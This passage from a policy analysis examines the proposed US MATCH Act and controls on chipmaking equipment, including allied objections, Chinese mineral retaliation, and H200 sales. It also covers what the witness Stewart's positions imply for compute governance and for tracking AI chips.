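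Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item reposted by Banks, a Republican supporter of the bill. The administration had not publicly taken a position, and technology companies were lobbying against the bill. In late November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include it. On 7 December, Darroch (2026) reported in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the Dutch trade minister was cutting short a visit to Qatar to argue for changes in Washington. The bill was not yet law, and a place in the Senate's draft would not guarantee that it passed, since the GAIN AI Act had been in the draft a year earlier and did not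 become law.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law, and expects the result to be almost impossible to change. That would stop a president from trading the controls away, as the administration did with other chip rules in 2025. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, a real drawback given how often BIS has had to revise its thresholds for the industry.

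### Lost sales and research

Equipment makers fund the development of new machines with profits from earlier ones, and China is one of their largest customers. It accounted for 36 percent of ASML's system sales in the last quarter of 2025. If the $9 billion estimate is annual, it equals about a quarter of the company's 2025 sales. ASML spends about 14 percent of sales on research, so if that ratio held, its research budget would shrink by about $1.3 billion a year. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

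The controls so far have cost American companies less than such figures suggest. Applied Materials estimated that the September 2025 extension of the Entity List would reduce its revenue in the next financial year by $600 million, or about 2 percent. Both Applied and Lam reported record revenue in their 2025 financial years, helped by demand for AI chips elsewhere. But a broad control on foundational equipment would cost more because it would apply to sales that earlier rules did not restrict.

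The bill's sponsors argue that matching controls by allies would help American toolmakers. The stricter rules those toolmakers face put "American companies last", according to a statement in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner. Matching controls would stop Tokyo Electron from taking orders that Lam has to refuse, but Lam still wouldn't get those orders. The controls would remove a competitive disadvantage without replacing the lost research money.

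### Faster Chinese self-sufficiency

The same lost orders could go to Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese fab would normally rather buy a proven foreign machine than help a local supplier work out the faults in a new one. Export controls take away that choice and give local suppliers revenue and experience. If the listed Chinese toolmakers kept growing at 42 percent a year while China's total equipment spending stayed flat, they would account for half of it by about 2028. Growth that fast seldom lasts, but their rise shows how quickly they might take advantage of a protected market.

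Stewart replies that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls, and the evidence supports her on Beijing's intent. Made in China 2025 came seven years before the October 2022 rules. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Beijing can evidently force its fabs to buy Chinese equipment without US controls pushing them to do so. But China's equipment imports kept rising in 2025, so local machines had not yet displaced foreign ones overall.

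Controls can also limit China's chip production even while they encourage Chinese toolmakers. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council and Commerce Department official, told NBC that equipment controls had already sharply reduced the quality and quantity of China's AI chips. A chip factory needs a machine for every step, so good Chinese etching tools are of limited use without adequate lithography.

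The objection therefore applies more strongly to Stewart's plan for foundational equipment than to the existing ban on EUV. Machines for older processes are easier to copy, and Chinese companies already make many of them. Controlling all such equipment would give those companies customers they might otherwise have had to compete for. A narrower control on lithography, inspection machines and critical parts would put pressure on the same fabs while giving local suppliers less new business. The MATCH Act's process for identifying hard-to-replace machines is closer to this approach, but its broad restrictions on the five named companies are not.

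### Allied resentment

By November 2026 the Dutch government was treating the bill as a question of sovereignty. Sjoerdsma said it went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it if Congress passed it, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's account of Politico's reporting, quoted the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The EU was also considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

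Šefčovič added that existing European controls were effective and allowed "no leakage". That claim doesn't answer the American complaint, which mostly concerns sales and servicing that European law permits. He also offered to deepen coordination with Washington on an equal footing, so the negotiated approach that Stewart prefers was still possible.

American pressure has worked before. Stan points out that the Netherlands criticised US restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls that year and later tightened them. Washington reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments about four months after issuing its October 2022 rules. Japan's controls took effect more than nine months after those rules, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after. On that record, 150 days might be long enough to reach an agreement but not to put it into force. The deadline would fit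 Stewart's sequence better if it counted a signed agreement as compliance and set a later date for the controls to take effect.

Using the foreign direct product rule also has a longer-term drawback. Each time Washington relies on the American parts in a foreign machine, it gives the manufacturer a reason to replace them. ASML could not do this quickly, but companies that make simpler machines might, and the rule would then be less effective the next time.

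### Chinese restrictions on minerals

China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced new equipment controls, and the next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Stewart cites this ban as proof that China will exploit its control of a supply chain. The ban is also evidence against the equipment controls she supports, because similar controls provoked it.

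The November 2025 truce is worse for her case, because it showed that Beijing could use minerals to make the United States suspend an export control. Koch expected Beijing to react to the MATCH Act too, and called a ban on all DUV exports "a pretty serious escalation". The Netherlands and Japan would also be exposed to retaliation if they joined the restrictions.

Stewart proposes tax credits to bring mineral extraction and processing to the United States or its allies. Writing the equipment controls into statute could also weaken Beijing's incentive to retaliate, because the president could no longer offer to lift them in return for minerals. But if China retaliated anyway, the president would have less to bargain with, and new mines and refineries take years to build. Stewart does not say in the testimony whether the controls should wait until these are built.

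## What her positions imply for governing AI through computing power

Stewart's testimony is mostly about cheap chips, but AI is part of why she worries about them. She told the commission that the course of geopolitics will probably depend on who can get the best AI chips. In April 2026, commenting on the MATCH Act, she extended her argument to quantity, telling NBC that letting China "scale technology just behind the cutting edge" does as much of a disservice as giving it the most advanced manufacturing technology. She was talking about chipmaking machines, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on whether Nvidia should sell China finished AI chips such as the H20 and the more powerful H200.

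Her known record is about trade and national security. She did not mention AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or limits on AI training in the testimony or in her remarks to NBC. Any implications for AI governance are therefore inferred from arguments she made for other purposes.

### Compute governance

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. These chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so governments can track them more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Compute governance relies on this to influence who can build or use powerful AI. Governments can try to find out who has large amounts of compute, direct it towards some users and away from others, and enforce rules, for example by denying compute to a company that skips a required safety test.

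US export controls mainly direct compute away from China, but put no limit on what American companies do with their own. Stewart's equipment controls would do the same at an earlier stage, by limiting how many chips China can make for itself.

### More chips in place of better ones

According to NBC's summary of Stewart's view, China could make up for lower-quality chips by producing more of them if it had enough DUV machines. On paper, a Chinese company could use 200,000 chips to match an American company that trains a model on 100,000 chips twice as fast. Keeping the best chips out of China would then raise the cost of Chinese AI without capping China's total compute.

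In practice the Chinese company would need more than twice as many chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and a larger cluster usually spends more time waiting for them. If the Chinese cluster lost an extra 20 percent of its output this way, it would need 250,000 chips. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, also tends to be lower in a fab without EUV, because the fab has to expose the finest layers several times and each pass can add defects. If the yield were half the American one and each wafer held the same number of chips, making those 250,000 chips would take five times as many wafers as making the American company's 100,000.

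Memory is another limit, because AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and the United States has restricted sales of that memory to China since December 2024. Electricity is probably a smaller problem. If each slower chip used as much power as a faster one, the Chinese cluster would need 2.5 times as much electricity, but Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, listed "enormous energy resources" among China's strengths in Senate testimony.

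Huawei already sells a system built this way. It links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's and used nearly four times the electricity. President Trump allowed H200 sales after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Feith, however, told the Senate that China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones. Both can be right, because Trump's conclusion was about whole systems and Feith was comparing single chips.

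How far China can take this depends on how many chips it can make. NBC's very loose estimate for SMIC and similar companies was hundreds of thousands of AI chips, if not millions. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's whole 2026 output would have only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. These are plans and forecasts, not delivery counts, but they suggest that China can equip some very large clusters while remaining far behind in total computing power.

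Every limit except electricity makes fabs and their machines more important, which supports Stewart's emphasis on equipment. But this argument applies only to machines that can make useful AI chips. Chips made at 65 nanometres would be too slow and use too much power, however many were used. Fabs working at 28 nanometres are a harder case, because their immersion DUV machines can also make much more advanced chips. Huawei's 7-nanometre chips were made with DUV machines alone. Alperovitch (2026) says in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* that this should have surprised nobody, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had already done the same. The AI argument is therefore a good reason to restrict immersion machines even when the buyer says it will make foundational chips. It gives little support to controls on other equipment for older chips, so Stewart has to defend those controls on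 grounds of trade and supply.

### Nvidia's sales to China

US policy on finished AI chips has moved in the opposite direction from Stewart's proposals on equipment. After the August 2025 deal on the H20, Trump announced in December that he would also allow sales of the H200. McGuire called the decision "a sea change" at a CFR briefing the next day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) put the H20 at about a sixth of the H200's power and described the H200 as well suited to large-scale training. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

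Beijing then held up most of the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but has since stopped shipping them. The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. That stockpile would match Huawei's planned 910C output for the year. But if an H200 costs about $27,000, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 90,000, so either Nvidia sold most of the stockpile in other quarters or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

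### Restrictions under pressure

Stewart's argument about leverage implies that the United States can keep restricting AI chips only as long as it can withstand Chinese retaliation. Events in 2025 support this. Washington had blocked sales of chip design software and aircraft parts to China by late May, and later eased those controls to get Beijing to relax its own on rare earth magnets (Fortune, 2025). The November suspension of the Entity List extension followed the same pattern. In both cases China applied pressure through minerals, not foundational chips, so more American fabs would not have relieved it.

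Retaliation explains the H200 decision less well. Trump announced it after a summit with Xi Jinping, but it also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Officials also had their own argument about Huawei. A country immune to Chinese pressure could still loosen its rules because its companies wanted the sales. Any compute rule that has to last for years, including a safety rule, would face the same commercial pressure.

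### Tracking chips and their users

Know Your Chip, Stewart's disclosure law, would trace chips that enter the United States inside other products, while the Chip Security Act would trace advanced AI chips after they leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to divert AI servers to China. Alperovitch put the alleged sales at about $2.5 billion since 2024 and said the servers went through a front company in Southeast Asia.

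One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server, since no signal can travel faster than light. The reply carries a cryptographic signature that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds, but one in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. If the smuggler disconnected the chip, investigators would know that it had stopped replying but not where it was.

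The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that location features would make American chips less secure. The risk depends on the design, and Alperovitch said his own proposal needed neither a GPS receiver nor new on-chip communications functions. He described the bill as a tool for investigators, not a "kill switch". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, argued that verification would ease BIS's fear of smuggling and so let it approve more exports.

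A chip's location does not show who is using it, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. Alperovitch gave the example of ByteDance, which planned to assemble Nvidia systems there, and asked for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. In November 2026 BIS introduced a rule on such remote access, saying it would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for many shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

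| Measure | Chips covered | What regulators could learn | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Chip (proposed) | Chips inside products imported into the US | Where each chip was designed and fabricated | AI chips abroad and their users |
| Chip Security Act (proposed) | Exported advanced AI chips | Roughly where a chip is after sale | Who uses it remotely, and for what |
| BIS remote-access rule (in force since 19 November 2026) | Advanced chips in data centres abroad | Which data centres seek to serve Chinese companies | What those companies train, and operators that evade the rule |

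A regulator could not use any of these measures to learn what model someone was training or whether it was dangerous. Know Your Chip is the furthest from that purpose, but its phased approach could still be useful for governing AI. A government could first require the largest cloud companies to identify their customers, then extend the requirement to smaller ones.

### Alperovitch's position

Alperovitch has taken a harder line on AI chips than Stewart is known to have taken, and her support for equipment controls does not commit her to his view. In testimony on 16 April 2026, he argued that computing power, not talent, data or money, limits both countries in AI, and that the United States should grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China. He compared selling them to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. He thought that no Chinese buyer could count as safely civilian,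 because Chinese law can compel any company to help the military.

He endorsed the AI Overwatch Act. According to his testimony, it would require notice to Congress, safeguards against military use, and a guarantee that exports would not reduce supply at home. The act is weaker than the ban he wants, because a duty to notify Congress implies that the administration will approve some sales.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act by July 2026. Senate leaders then planned to put it and the Chip Security Act in the defence bill with the MATCH Act, according to a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The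 two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

### Selling or withholding AI chips

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies will keep depending on American technology if they can buy it, and that a US ban hands the market to Huawei. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, made this case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), arguing that restrictions had sped up China's progress. It pointed out that Beijing banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington allowed H20 sales. But Beijing's ban is also a problem for the argument, because American sales cannot create dependence if Beijing blocks them.

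Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it wants some American chips without relying on them. By July 2026 it had reportedly let Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance buy H200s, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that opposes the sales. By November it was refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought Beijing preferred to build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing can therefore use imports to supply its best AI companies while reserving most of the market for Huawei. Open sales would probably add to China's computing power in the short term but do little to keep it dependent on American chips.

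The safety argument for withholding chips is that American companies with a year's lead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. But the export controls don't require them to use the lead for testing. Alperovitch expects AI systems to start accelerating their own improvement, and thinks the first country to reach that point may gain an advantage that others can never overcome. A company that believed this would have a strong reason not to pause. Stewart's proposals could help preserve a lead, but making American developers use it for safety would take separate rules.

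Critics worry that denying China chips loses time rather than gaining it, by convincing each side that it is in a race and pushing China to build a supply chain outside American control. But Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, and it turned away American chips even when it could have had them. Denial probably speeds up the separation of the two supply chains without being its main cause.

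The separation matters for compute governance because Washington's power over a chip comes from the American technology used to make it. The United States can attach conditions such as location checks or a ban on military use to an H200, but not to a Huawei chip made with Chinese machines. Stewart's equipment controls could delay the day when China has enough such chips to train the most powerful models. After that, a limit on training that covered Chinese companies would need Beijing's agreement and some way for each side to check the other's data centres.
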